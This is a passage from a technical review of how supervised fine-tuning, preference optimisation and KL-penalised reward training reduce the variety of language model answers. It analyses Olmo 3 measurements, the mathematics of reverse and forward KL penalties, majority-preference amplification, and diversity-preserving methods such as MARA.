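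Sampling at T = 0.6 may also exaggerate the loss of variety in meaning. Suppose a base model divides its answers evenly between two options and the trained model divides them 80 to 20. At T = 1, two samples differ 50% of the time for the base model and 32% for the trained one, so the trained model retains 64% of the variety. At T = 0.6, the even split stays even, but 80 to 20 becomes 91 to 9, and the retained share falls to 33%. The researchers also tested the base model at its recommended settings (T = 1, top-p 0.7), where its embedding distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32. This small difference shows that the base model's variety doesn't depend much on the settings, but it doesn't show how varied the trained models would be at a higher temperature.

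### What narrow fine-tuning data does

Supervised fine-tuning for the reasoning line used about 2.3 million worked answers, all from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Even a model that covered all of these answers perfectly would have only as much variety as those two similar models.

The instruction line started from the reasoning line's supervised fine-tuned model rather than from the base model. Its developers trained it on 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. This restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, so fine-tuning can add variety to a model that has lost it if the new data are varied enough.

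DPO then removed 23 points from the instruction line but only 4 from the reasoning line, which had little variety left. The two lines ended with similar variety, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply a model loses variety, but not how much it has at the end. They still advise developers who value variety to avoid fine-tuning on the answers of only one or two models.

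This advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because nobody trained two models that differ only in the number of teachers. The two lines also differ in their kinds of tasks, their starting points, and whether the examples include written reasoning. The instruction line lost more at fine-tuning on IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit) and WildBench (requests from real users), so the paper's statement that the reasoning line lost more on all 15 tasks is slightly wrong.

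The habit of reasoning before answering could also have caused the narrowing. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues had the reasoning models skip this step by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. On most tasks the answers stayed about as similar as before, while accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. Variety did recover in summaries of news articles, although the researchers report that it never recovered. The distance rose from 0.09 to 0.22, against 0.28 for the base model. Without reasoning, a language model acting as judge preferred the model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 50% of the time, down from 98%, so some of the regained variety probably came from worse writing.

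The 93% retained by reinforcement learning alone is less impressive than it looks, because that training changed the models' abilities much less. On GSM8K, the six models got 50–61% of first answers right, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the finished instruction model and 93% for the finished reasoning model. Much of the retained variety is therefore the base model's own mix of right and wrong answers.

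One of the six improved considerably after a longer run with programming rewards, solving 66.5% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, up from 1.6%. The embedding distance between all its answers stayed close to the base model's (0.44, against 0.41). But the distance between its correct programs was only 0.07, against 0.12 for the base model, so most of the remaining variety lay outside the correct programs.

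### Removed mistakes and lost alternatives

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If the second distance falls too, the model's correct answers have also become less varied.

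For the instruction line, their measurements give:

| Task | All answers, base → final | Correct answers only, base → final | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
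| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The last column divides the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers. It doesn't fully agree with the percentages in Karouzos and colleagues' text, which are 83.4% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The large disagreement is on MBPP, where removed mistakes account for 38% of the drop, so the two shares seem to be switched in the text. For the reasoning line, the same calculation gives 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP.

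The percentages also give only a rough split. The distance between correct answers can be measured only for prompts with at least two correct answers. For the base model these are the easier prompts, while for a trained model they include many harder ones, so the models are compared on different sets of questions. The split is least certain for HumanEval, because the paper gives the base model's accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

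A separate measure compares the structure of correct programs. On HumanEval, two correct programs differed by an average of 0.59 for both the base and instruction models, and 0.53 for the reasoning model. On MBPP, the average was 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for the instruction model and 0.59 for the reasoning model. This supports the view that the narrowing on HumanEval came almost entirely from removing mistakes, while the narrowing on MBPP also removed working alternatives.

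Losing some correct solutions matters little to a user who needs only one, unless repeated attempts then solve fewer problems. After 16 attempts, the finished models mostly solved at least as many problems as the base model. On MATH-Geometry, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 50% for the base model to 60% for the reasoning model and 63% for the instruction model. On IFEval, it rose from 74% to about 90%. On MBPP, it barely changed, with 54% for the base model, 58% for the reasoning model and 53% for the instruction model. Sixteen attempts may be too few to show a loss, since some studies found that base models lead only after hundreds.

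Narrow models gain less from voting. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but the reasoning model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Most of this difference arises because the reasoning model had few errors left for voting to correct. MATH-Algebra allows a fairer comparison, because the reasoning model without its reasoning and a model trained only by reinforcement learning were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 7 points to the reasoning model's accuracy and 15 points to that of the other model, whose correct answers were about twice as varied.

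Narrowing more clearly hurt performance on *TruthfulQA*, which tests whether models repeat widely held falsehoods. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 28.5% for the base model to 19.3% for the reasoning model and 19.6% for the instruction model. Accuracy on the first answer also fell slightly, from 10.0% to 8.6% and 8.1%, respectively. Training removed correct answers and kept many of the myths, as sharpening does when the common answer is false.

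### Tasks with several good answers

Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so researchers can't separate mistakes from alternatives in the same way. For stories, the effective number of distinct answers fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both finished models. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. This suggests much of the base model's variety was bad writing. Off-topic text also increases embedding distance.

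But the judge compared two stories at a time, so its verdicts could not reflect how similar a model's 16 stories were to one another. The assistant is better for someone who wants one story, but a teacher whose students each ask for one, or a writer looking for ideas, may prefer a less polished, more varied model. Karouzos and colleagues also cite studies in which people who brainstormed or wrote with a language model produced more similar ideas and texts.

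PRISM, a collection of prompts on contested topics, had one of the largest losses. The final instruction and reasoning models each retained only 22% of the base model's variety, though the judge still preferred their answers more than 90% of the time. The contradiction score fell from 1.09 for the base model to 1.04 for the reasoning model and 0.95 for the instruction model. Karouzos and colleagues interpret these scores to mean that the instruction model also takes a narrower range of positions. The reasoning model still contradicted itself across samples, but they can't tell whether it expressed different views or was incoherent.

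Summaries of news articles lost about as much variety as answers on contested topics, but this loss is less clearly harmful because good summaries of the same article should have similar content. After alignment training, the models kept only about 20% of the base model's variety on XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries, while their win rate against human-written summaries rose from 27% to at least 95%.

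The view that outputs narrow mainly because they become more reliable therefore fits HumanEval and summarization well. It partly fits mathematics, where users lose alternative solutions that they seldom need. It fits contested questions and stories poorly, since different answers can be equally good. Karouzos and colleagues rank the tasks similarly. They also cite Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models kept more variety among high-quality outputs, which supports the reliability view outside Karouzos and colleagues' own tests.

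### Whether the other answers are still available

A user can often get a different answer by asking for it. If a model recommends meat recipes by default but vegan ones to users who say they are vegan, its narrow default does little harm. Dierking and colleagues use "default collapse" for a narrowing of the answers a model gives when no perspective is requested, and "steerability" for its ability to take a requested perspective. They tested whether training that causes default collapse also reduces steerability.

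They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions each, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The questions cover six cultural values, and the two actions stand for opposite sides of one value. For each value, the researchers trained one model toward each side, which made 12 training runs per model and method. They then measured three things on questions outside the training set:

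- how often the model chose the trained side when the prompt favored neither;
- how often it followed both of two instructions, one for each side (steerability);
- how often it could identify which action matched each side (recognition).

The results for Llama-3.1, averaged over the 12 runs, were:

| | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
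| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated steerability on multiple-choice questions, even on topics left out of the training. The loss was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. Another model rated those answers from 1 to 7, where 7 fully supports the requested side and 4 is neutral. When the researchers asked for the side that training opposed, fine-tuning lowered the average rating from 6.28 to 5.12, so the model still argued for that side on average. The multiple-choice result therefore overstates how much of the opposing perspective the model lost.

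The recovery in the last column supports this. Training the model only to recognize which action matches which side restored steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between near-identical tasks. The tuning also had side effects, and in one of the 12 runs only 21% of the free-text answers were usable.

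A model's default can collapse without much loss of steerability. When GPT-4.1 mini was trained with DPO, its default collapsed almost completely at every regularization strength, but steerability stayed above 80% at the strongest (β = 2) and fell below 25% at the weakest (β = 0.05). A developer could therefore give a model a firm default and keep the alternatives available on request, but would need to measure both.

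The RLHF experiments also tested the effect of disagreement among the people supplying preferences. With very weak regularization (β = 0.001), a model trained on unanimous preferences chose the trained side on 92% of questions. The figure was 93% when a random quarter of the preferences went the other way, and 70% when the split was 55–45. The minority's view thus had almost no effect on the model's default until the minority was nearly as large as the majority.

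These controlled experiments used a deliberately one-sided signal and one run per setting, whereas developers usually train on many goals at once. Steerability also fell less on real survey questions. Dierking and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 toward the majority position of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, using questions on which the two groups disagree. Steerability fell from an already low 46% to 31%. Before this training, the model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the questions.

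## Why reward training narrows a language model's behavior

Reward training makes a language model's answers more similar when the penalty for departing from the reference policy is too weak to offset small differences in reward between good answers. Training can then narrow the model further by stopping at a worse solution than the best one available. The penalty pulls the model toward the reference policy, so on its own it preserves whatever variety that policy has. The common explanation, that models narrow because the penalty is a reverse KL divergence, which is mode-seeking, is therefore only partly right. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), for example, criticize the field's focus on the standard reverse KL and describe other f-divergences as an overlooked solution to falling pass@k scores.

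### The optimum of reward training with a penalty

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to a complete answer y, ref(y) the reference policy's probability for it, and R(y) its reward. The usual objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / ref(y)], summed over the answers.

This is the average reward minus β × KL(policy || reference). To find the policy that maximizes it, define

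G(y) = ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all answers. Taking the logarithm and rearranging gives R(y) = β ln G(y) − β ln ref(y) + β ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels the terms with ref(y) and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π || G)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so J is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which means π = G. G has the same form as exponentially weighted demonstrations, with the reference policy in place of the demonstrators.

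The objective thus involves a reverse KL in two senses. The penalty compares the policy with the reference, and the rewritten objective compares the policy with the target G. The penalty helps determine G, while the divergence from G matters only when the policy fails to match G.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, used this reading to explain why the penalty helps. Without it, the best policy always gives the single answer with the highest reward, even if training tries every possible answer and the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, G is a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(R/β) as the evidence. They conclude that the penalty explains how such training preserves the fluency and diversity of the original model. They also point out that a model can fail either because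 the target is wrong or because training doesn't get close to it.

### Small differences in reward

GX-Chen and colleagues examined whether the target is varied in the first place. Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's, so

G(y₁) / G(y₂) = [ref(y₁) / ref(y₂)] × exp([R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β)

Suppose the reference policy finds two answers equally likely, and their rewards differ by 0.1. In the target distribution at β = 1, the higher-reward answer is 1.1 times as likely as the other. The ratio rises to 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A learned reward model could easily score two equally good answers 0.1 apart, and a model that reached this last target would then give only one of them.

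Raising β also weakens the separation between good and bad answers. At β = 1, the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 grows by a factor of only 2.7 relative to an answer with a reward of 0. To remove bad answers and keep several good ones, β has to be much smaller than the gap between good and bad but larger than the gaps among the good answers. If the good answers lie within 0.1 of each other and the bad ones are one point lower, β = 0.2 works well. The good answers shift by a factor of at most 1.65 relative to each other, and the bad ones become about 150 times less likely relative to the best. If the good answers are spread over half a point and the bad ones begin just below them, no value of β removes the bad answers without also suppressing some of the good ones.

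GX-Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulation with 100 possible answers. With a small β, the policy collapsed onto the answer with the highest reward. With a large β, it covered the good answers better, though not perfectly, but gave more probability to the poor ones.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely in the target. In another simulation, one good answer had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was 6.7 times less likely under the reference policy. The two are equally likely in the target only if β = 0.25 / ln 6.7 ≈ 0.13. At β = 0.15, the answer with the lower reward is slightly more likely. At β = 0.01, the answer with the higher reward is about ten billion times as likely. Developers usually choose one β for all prompts, so they can't balance every pair of good answers this way.

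### Equal rewards

In training with checkable rewards, a correct answer usually earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. Two correct answers earn the same reward, so the exponential term is exp(0) = 1, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference policy for any β. In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation, one of two correct answers was 15 times as likely as the other, both under the reference policy and after training.

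GX-Chen and colleagues treat equal rewards as a cause of collapse, because lowering β never makes the rarer of two correct answers more competitive. But the target keeps all the variety that the reference policy had among correct answers and removes only the incorrect ones, as a perfect filter would. Equal rewards therefore explain why reward training doesn't restore variety that an earlier stage removed, but not why a trained model would have less variety among its correct answers than its reference policy.

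Reward training can narrow a language model's behavior in ways the target doesn't explain. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model always giving the same number. Most of these settled on 1, which the original model was more likely to write, but the others settled on 2. The target never favors the less likely of two equally rewarded answers, so the runs that ended on 2 must have missed it. The runs that ended on 1 probably missed it too, unless the original model already wrote 1 almost every time.

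### Forward KL as the penalty

If reverse KL as a penalty were the cause, changing its direction should restore the lost answers. With β × KL(reference || policy) as the penalty, the optimum has a different form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so R(y) + β ref(y)/π(y) must have the same value for every answer. Calling that value Λ gives

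π(y) = β ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is larger than the highest reward and has the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model under this penalty too.

When rewards differ, the forward-KL penalty does keep more of the worse answer. The table shows how often the optimal policy would give it, for two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy and whose rewards differ by 0.1:

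| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴² % | 0.5% |

At β = 0.001, the forward-KL optimum still gives the worse answer once in 200 samples, but someone who samples 16 answers has only an 8% chance of seeing it.

The forward-KL penalty doesn't restore useful coverage because it preserves the reference policy's bad answers along with its good ones. If the best answer earns a reward of 1 and β = 0.01, a wrong answer that earns 0 keeps at least about 1% of its reference probability. With a reverse-KL penalty, it would almost disappear. Neither penalty distinguishes rare good answers from rare bad ones, because only the reward depends on whether an answer is good.

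GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the forward-penalized objective doesn't, in general, minimize forward KL between the policy and any fixed target. The usual expectation that forward KL covers every mode therefore doesn't apply here. They add that GRPO's developers may have accidentally estimated forward KL when they meant to use reverse KL, so the name of a penalty doesn't always match what a training run did.

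The first version of the paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues claimed that coverage "depends primarily on other factors" than the type of KL. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), more cautiously lists the type of penalty as one of four things that jointly determine the target, along with the reward, the reference policy and β. It still claims that both directions of KL tend to concentrate the target on a single region of high reward when β is small or correct answers earn equal rewards. The table supports the more cautious wording, since the direction makes a large difference to rare answers at small β. The claim about equal rewards holds only if the reference policy already concentrates on one region.

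### Majority preferences

Rewards learned from human comparisons are rarely equal, because people disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what reward training does with that disagreement. RLHF usually fits its reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the share p of raters who prefer y₁ to y₂ is

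p = 1 / (1 + exp[R(y₂) − R(y₁)])

Solving for the difference in reward gives R(y₁) − R(y₂) = ln [p / (1 − p)]. Substituting this into the ratio formula gives

G(y₁) / G(y₂) = [ref(y₁) / ref(y₂)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Training therefore raises the odds of the vote to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. DPO has the same optimum.

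If 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, the odds in its favor are 1.5. At β = 0.1 they become 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, so with equal reference probabilities the model gives the preferred answer about 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues give the example of an 80–20 split, which becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
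| 55% | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the vote shares exactly if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. At β = 0.01, a 51% majority is enough to almost eliminate the other answer.

Slocum and colleagues illustrate the harm with a geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another. Suppose only the less popular technique solves the problem. A model that matched the 60–40 split would almost certainly try that technique at least once in 16 attempts. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would have only a 24% chance of doing so.

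Whether the minority's answer is worth keeping depends on why people disagree. If every rater makes occasional random errors, training a model to follow the majority removes the errors, as greedy decoding does in chess when players make different mistakes. Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a preference dataset in which raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and they cite research that attributes much of this disagreement to noise. But if raters disagree because they have different values or tastes, the same training removes the minority's view.

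Agreement rates alone can't distinguish the two causes. Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite two RLHF projects in which pairs of raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Raters would agree 68% of the time if every comparison split 80–20, or if 36% of comparisons were unanimous and the rest were coin flips. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 split would almost eliminate the minority answer, while a coin flip would leave the two answers in the same ratio as in the reference model.

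Real training amplifies majorities, but less than the formula predicts. In the cultural-dilemma experiments by Dierking and colleagues, a model trained at β = 0.001 on preferences split 55–45 chose the majority's side on 70% of new questions. If the reward model had learned the split exactly and training had reached its optimum, the figure would have been almost 100%. The reward model may have learned a weaker preference, and the policy may have stopped short of its target or generalized incompletely to the new questions.

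### Does the penalty cause the loss or limit it?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, whereas Korbak, Perez and Buckley say the penalty preserves diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty opposes.

The formula supports the last two positions. Increasing β always moves the target toward the reference policy, and removing the penalty leaves an objective that a policy can maximize by always giving one answer. If the penalty caused the collapse, increasing β would make it worse.

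Slocum and colleagues identify a real limitation of the penalty. Like any reverse KL, it combines an entropy term, which rewards variety, with a term that rewards answers likely under the reference policy. Both terms have the same weight, β, so a developer who lowers β to give the reward more influence also weakens the incentive for variety. Slocum and colleagues propose weighting the two terms separately. Their criticism therefore applies to the shared weight, and the evidence doesn't show that removing the penalty would make a model more varied.

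### If raters prefer typical answers

The preferences themselves may also favor common answers. Raters may like familiar phrasing, the expected plot or the usual approach to a problem. Suppose this adds a bonus of α ln ref(y) to the reward for each answer. The optimum is then proportional to

ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R(y)/β)

Reward training now raises the reference probabilities to a power above one, which also sharpens the distribution over whole answers. With α = β = 0.1 the power is 2, so an answer that was 15 times as likely as an equally good one becomes 225 times as likely. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 the power is 11, and the ratio exceeds 8 trillion.

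The bias among raters can be so mild that someone looking at individual comparisons would hardly notice it. With α = 0.1, an answer 15 times as likely as an equally good one gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 15 = 0.27, which means about 57% of raters prefer it.

The evidence in Korbak, Perez and Buckley's paper is indirect. They cite earlier work suggesting that crowdworkers may be biased toward particular varieties of a language, and note that most RLHF studies recruited raters only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. If raters mark down writing in a dialect that is less common in the reference policy's training data, reward training will make that dialect rarer. These raters would be favoring one group's typical writing, which is a narrower preference than favoring likely answers in general.

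There is also some evidence that alignment training doesn't simply favor typical human writing. Slocum and colleagues cite a study of academic papers, which found that words typical of ChatGPT became far more frequent after its release, so those words must have been less common in earlier human writing. A direct test of the bias would count how often raters preferred the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, using pairs of answers they judged equally accurate.

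### Nonzero probability is not coverage

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that with a KL penalty, the trained model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The paper derives the same optimum as above and points out that exp(R/β) is always positive. If the reference policy gives every answer some probability (called full support), the optimum therefore does too.

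The derivation is correct, but the conclusion about collapse does not follow. In the example with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the worse answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A system that sampled a billion answers per second for the age of the universe would almost certainly never produce it.

Coverage requires each good answer to have enough probability to appear in practice. The effective number of answers, which is e to the power of the entropy, measures this better than counting the answers with nonzero probability. A 60–40 split between two answers has an effective number of 1.96. Training at β = 0.1 changes the split to 98–2 and lowers the effective number to 1.09, although both answers still have nonzero probability.

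The penalty prevents collapse if its weight β is large enough. If the rewards of all answers lie within a range of width w, training can change the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers by a factor of at most exp(w/β). With β = w, the factor is at most 2.7, so a model with a varied reference policy stays varied. With β = w/100, the limit is e¹⁰⁰, which is too large to prevent collapse.

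### Why training can miss a varied target

Even when the target is varied, the trained policy may not be. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* studies this for rewards of 1 and 0, where the ideal solution is simple. If the reference policy is right with probability A, the target is right with probability

μ = A e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A e^(1/β))

As β approaches zero, the target approaches the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and its right answers in their old proportions. The target gets close to the filtered model even before β is very small. If the reference policy is right half the time, β = 0.45 makes the target right 90% of the time, and β = 0.1 makes it right 99.995% of the time. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, reaching 90% requires β = 0.23. The same β can therefore produce targets with very different accuracy for a weak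 model and a strong one.

Some developers omit the penalty for long reasoning tasks because they consider it too restrictive. With binary rewards, a model that always gives the same correct answer then scores as well as one that varies among all the correct answers, so how much variety remains depends on how training happens to proceed.

**Limited models.** The paper shows how a limited model can lose answers with a language of three tokens (0, 1 and 2) and texts that are three tokens long. A text is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible texts. The starting model is right 35% of the time. The trained model can see only the previous token, so when it chooses the last token it can't look back at the first one. With exact gradients instead of samples, training gave:

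| 1/β | Entropy | Where the probability goes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 37% on 000, the rest over many texts |
| 5 | 1.10 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 97% on 000 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 99.6% on 000 |

The filtered model, which is the ideal, has an entropy of about 2.0. The trained model is more varied than this at 1/β = 2 and much less varied at 1/β = 10. When β is small, correctness counts far more than staying close to the starting model, and the easiest way for a limited model to be correct is to memorize a few texts.

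Minimizing forward KL from the filtered model gives a policy that covers all nine correct texts much better, but it is right only 39% of the time. A developer who needs correct answers might reasonably prefer the narrower policy, which is more accurate for this model.

The model's limits explain only part of the collapse. A model that sees only the previous token can write three different texts, one for each possible middle token, and still always be right. For example, it can write 000, 111 and 222 with the same relative probabilities as in the starting model. This policy is as accurate as one that writes only 000 and closer to the starting model, so it scores higher for every β above zero. A model of this kind that never errs must drop from nine texts to three, but the further drop to one happens because training fails to find the best available policy.

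The paper found a similar failure in a model that can see both earlier tokens and could therefore represent the filtered model exactly. With a small β, training from the starting model still collapsed, because the strong early push toward correct answers drove the model toward a single text before the penalty could spread the probability out. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β reduced the collapse considerably.

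Sampling can also narrow a model's behavior, because in practice training estimates each update from a limited number of answers. Suppose two correct answers are equally likely under the reference policy, but one batch happens to contain more copies of the first. While some sampled answers are still wrong, the update makes each correct answer in the batch more likely in proportion to how often it appears. The first answer therefore gains more, and the next batch will probably contain even more copies of it. Many methods subtract the batch's average reward, so this effect stops when all the sampled answers are correct, but one of the two answers may have nearly disappeared by then.

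The penalty only weakly counteracts this narrowing. If the second answer has fallen to 1%, the penalty gives it an advantage of β ln 99 over the first. At β = 0.001 this is 0.005, compared with a reward difference of 1 between right and wrong answers. A batch of 32 samples would also contain no copies of the second answer 72% of the time, and training can't reinforce an answer that it doesn't sample. This could explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the number 2, although they did not test this explanation.

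Reverse KL matters in this second stage because a limited policy that minimizes it to a varied target can drop modes, as the single Gaussian did. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* reports that training with divergences closer to forward KL, measured from the filtered model, has produced more diverse answers. It also cites work in which forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence improved both pass@1 and pass@k. These results support changing the divergence, but they don't show that reverse KL explains most of the loss of diversity in ordinary models.

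### Why Olmo kept its variety under reinforcement learning

The Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety, although the theory seems to predict a severe loss. Four differences between the theory and the experiment could explain the discrepancy.

The six Olmo models were probably far from their optimum and so had little opportunity to collapse. With binary rewards and β = 0.1, if a base model is right 56% of the time, the optimal policy is right more than 99.99% of the time. The Olmo models barely moved from 56% on GSM8K, though the formula describes the result of perfect training on the training prompts.

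Checkable rewards treat all correct answers alike, so the training target removes mistakes but preserves the mix of correct answers. The theory therefore doesn't predict a severe loss of variety. Preference training, by contrast, uses graded rewards, which can amplify small majorities. This fits the further loss of variety in Olmo's instruction line during DPO.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the reference policy, the model it starts from. In the full reasoning and instruction lines, fine-tuning and DPO had already narrowed that model. Answers with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the narrowed model, so the theory predicts the small changes that Karouzos and colleagues measured at this stage. It also predicts that reinforcement learning won't restore the lost answers.

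The variety measure may miss some losses of variety. Karouzos and colleagues' average includes many tasks that the reward didn't cover, while the theory concerns the probabilities of individual answers. The model with the longer run on programming rewards lost variety among its correct programs, which doesn't follow from the equal-reward target. This loss may have come from limited sampling or the path that training took, though the comparison with the base model is uncertain.

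GX-Chen and colleagues found a similarly modest loss with graded rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a learned reward model and two standard reinforcement-learning methods. A measure of variety in meaning fell 12%, from 0.220 to about 0.193, while variety in wording rose from 0.413 to about 0.50. In practice, reward training seems to go only part of the way toward the extreme targets its objective defines. Longer training or a smaller β could take it further, so the Olmo result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety in general.

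Comparing the probabilities of individual correct answers before and after training would test the explanations more directly. If rewards are equal and training works as the formula describes, the ratios between those probabilities should stay the same. If the ratios change in different directions across random seeds, sampling is the more likely cause. If they consistently shift toward answers that were already more probable under the reference policy, the reward may favor typical answers.

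## Methods that keep several good behaviors and drop poor ones

Reward training moves a model toward a target that can be specified in advance, so the most direct way to keep several good answers is to specify a different target. Other methods change how training measures the distance to the target, give variety its own weight, use a label to select the behavior, or leave the model unchanged and change how people sample from it. The methods differ in whether the answers stay good and whether the variety they restore resembles human variety.

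### Making all good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues used their formula for the ratio between two answers in the target to design a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It changes only the rewards. For each batch of sampled answers, it works as follows:

1. Set a threshold τ for a good answer. It can be a constant if the range of rewards is known, or an upper percentile of the rewards in the batch.
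2. Among the answers at or above τ, find the one that the reference policy considers most likely. This answer, z, is the anchor.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with R(z) + β[ln ref(z) − ln ref(y)], and leave the other rewards as they are.
4. Run the usual reinforcement-learning update.

The target gives each answer y a probability proportional to ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). With the new reward, this quantity equals ref(z) exp(R(z)/β) for every good answer, where z is the anchor. Suppose the reference policy copies the drivers at the obstacle, safe actions earn 1, squeezing past earns 0, β = 0.1, and the anchor is passing on the left. The reward then rises to 1.05 for passing on the right and to 1.12 for waiting. The target gives each of the three safe actions a third of the probability and squeezing past less than two in a million.

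Ordinary training nearly always collapsed on the task of writing either 1 or 2, but many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. This worked with either a reverse-KL or a forward-KL penalty.

The results on real user requests were more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward model and scored its answers with a second reward model. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement-learning method.

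| Model | Second reward model's score | Variety in wording | Variety in meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say on their project page that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. MARA did maintain quality, but variety in meaning stayed below the starting model's, and the gains over GRPO in the other columns are mostly no larger than two standard errors.

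A model trained with MARA to propose drug molecules found 4–12% more distinct high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, a leading method, but its molecules were no more varied in overall structure.

The chat result may reflect a limit of MARA's target, which gives equal probability to each good text rather than each idea. One idea can have many more acceptable wordings than another. If 1,000 acceptable texts praise a city and 10 criticize it, about 99% of answers will praise it. The method also gives its largest bonuses to texts that are very unlikely under the reference policy, so it depends on the reward model to screen out strange ones.

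### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different correction, inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the share of the sampled group that gave the same answer. Suppose two correct answers each earn a reward of 1, and a group of 16 samples contains the first 12 times and the second 4 times. The first answer's reward becomes 1/0.75 = 1.33 and the second's 1/0.25 = 4. The rewards for each answer then total 16, so the more common answer is no longer reinforced more strongly.

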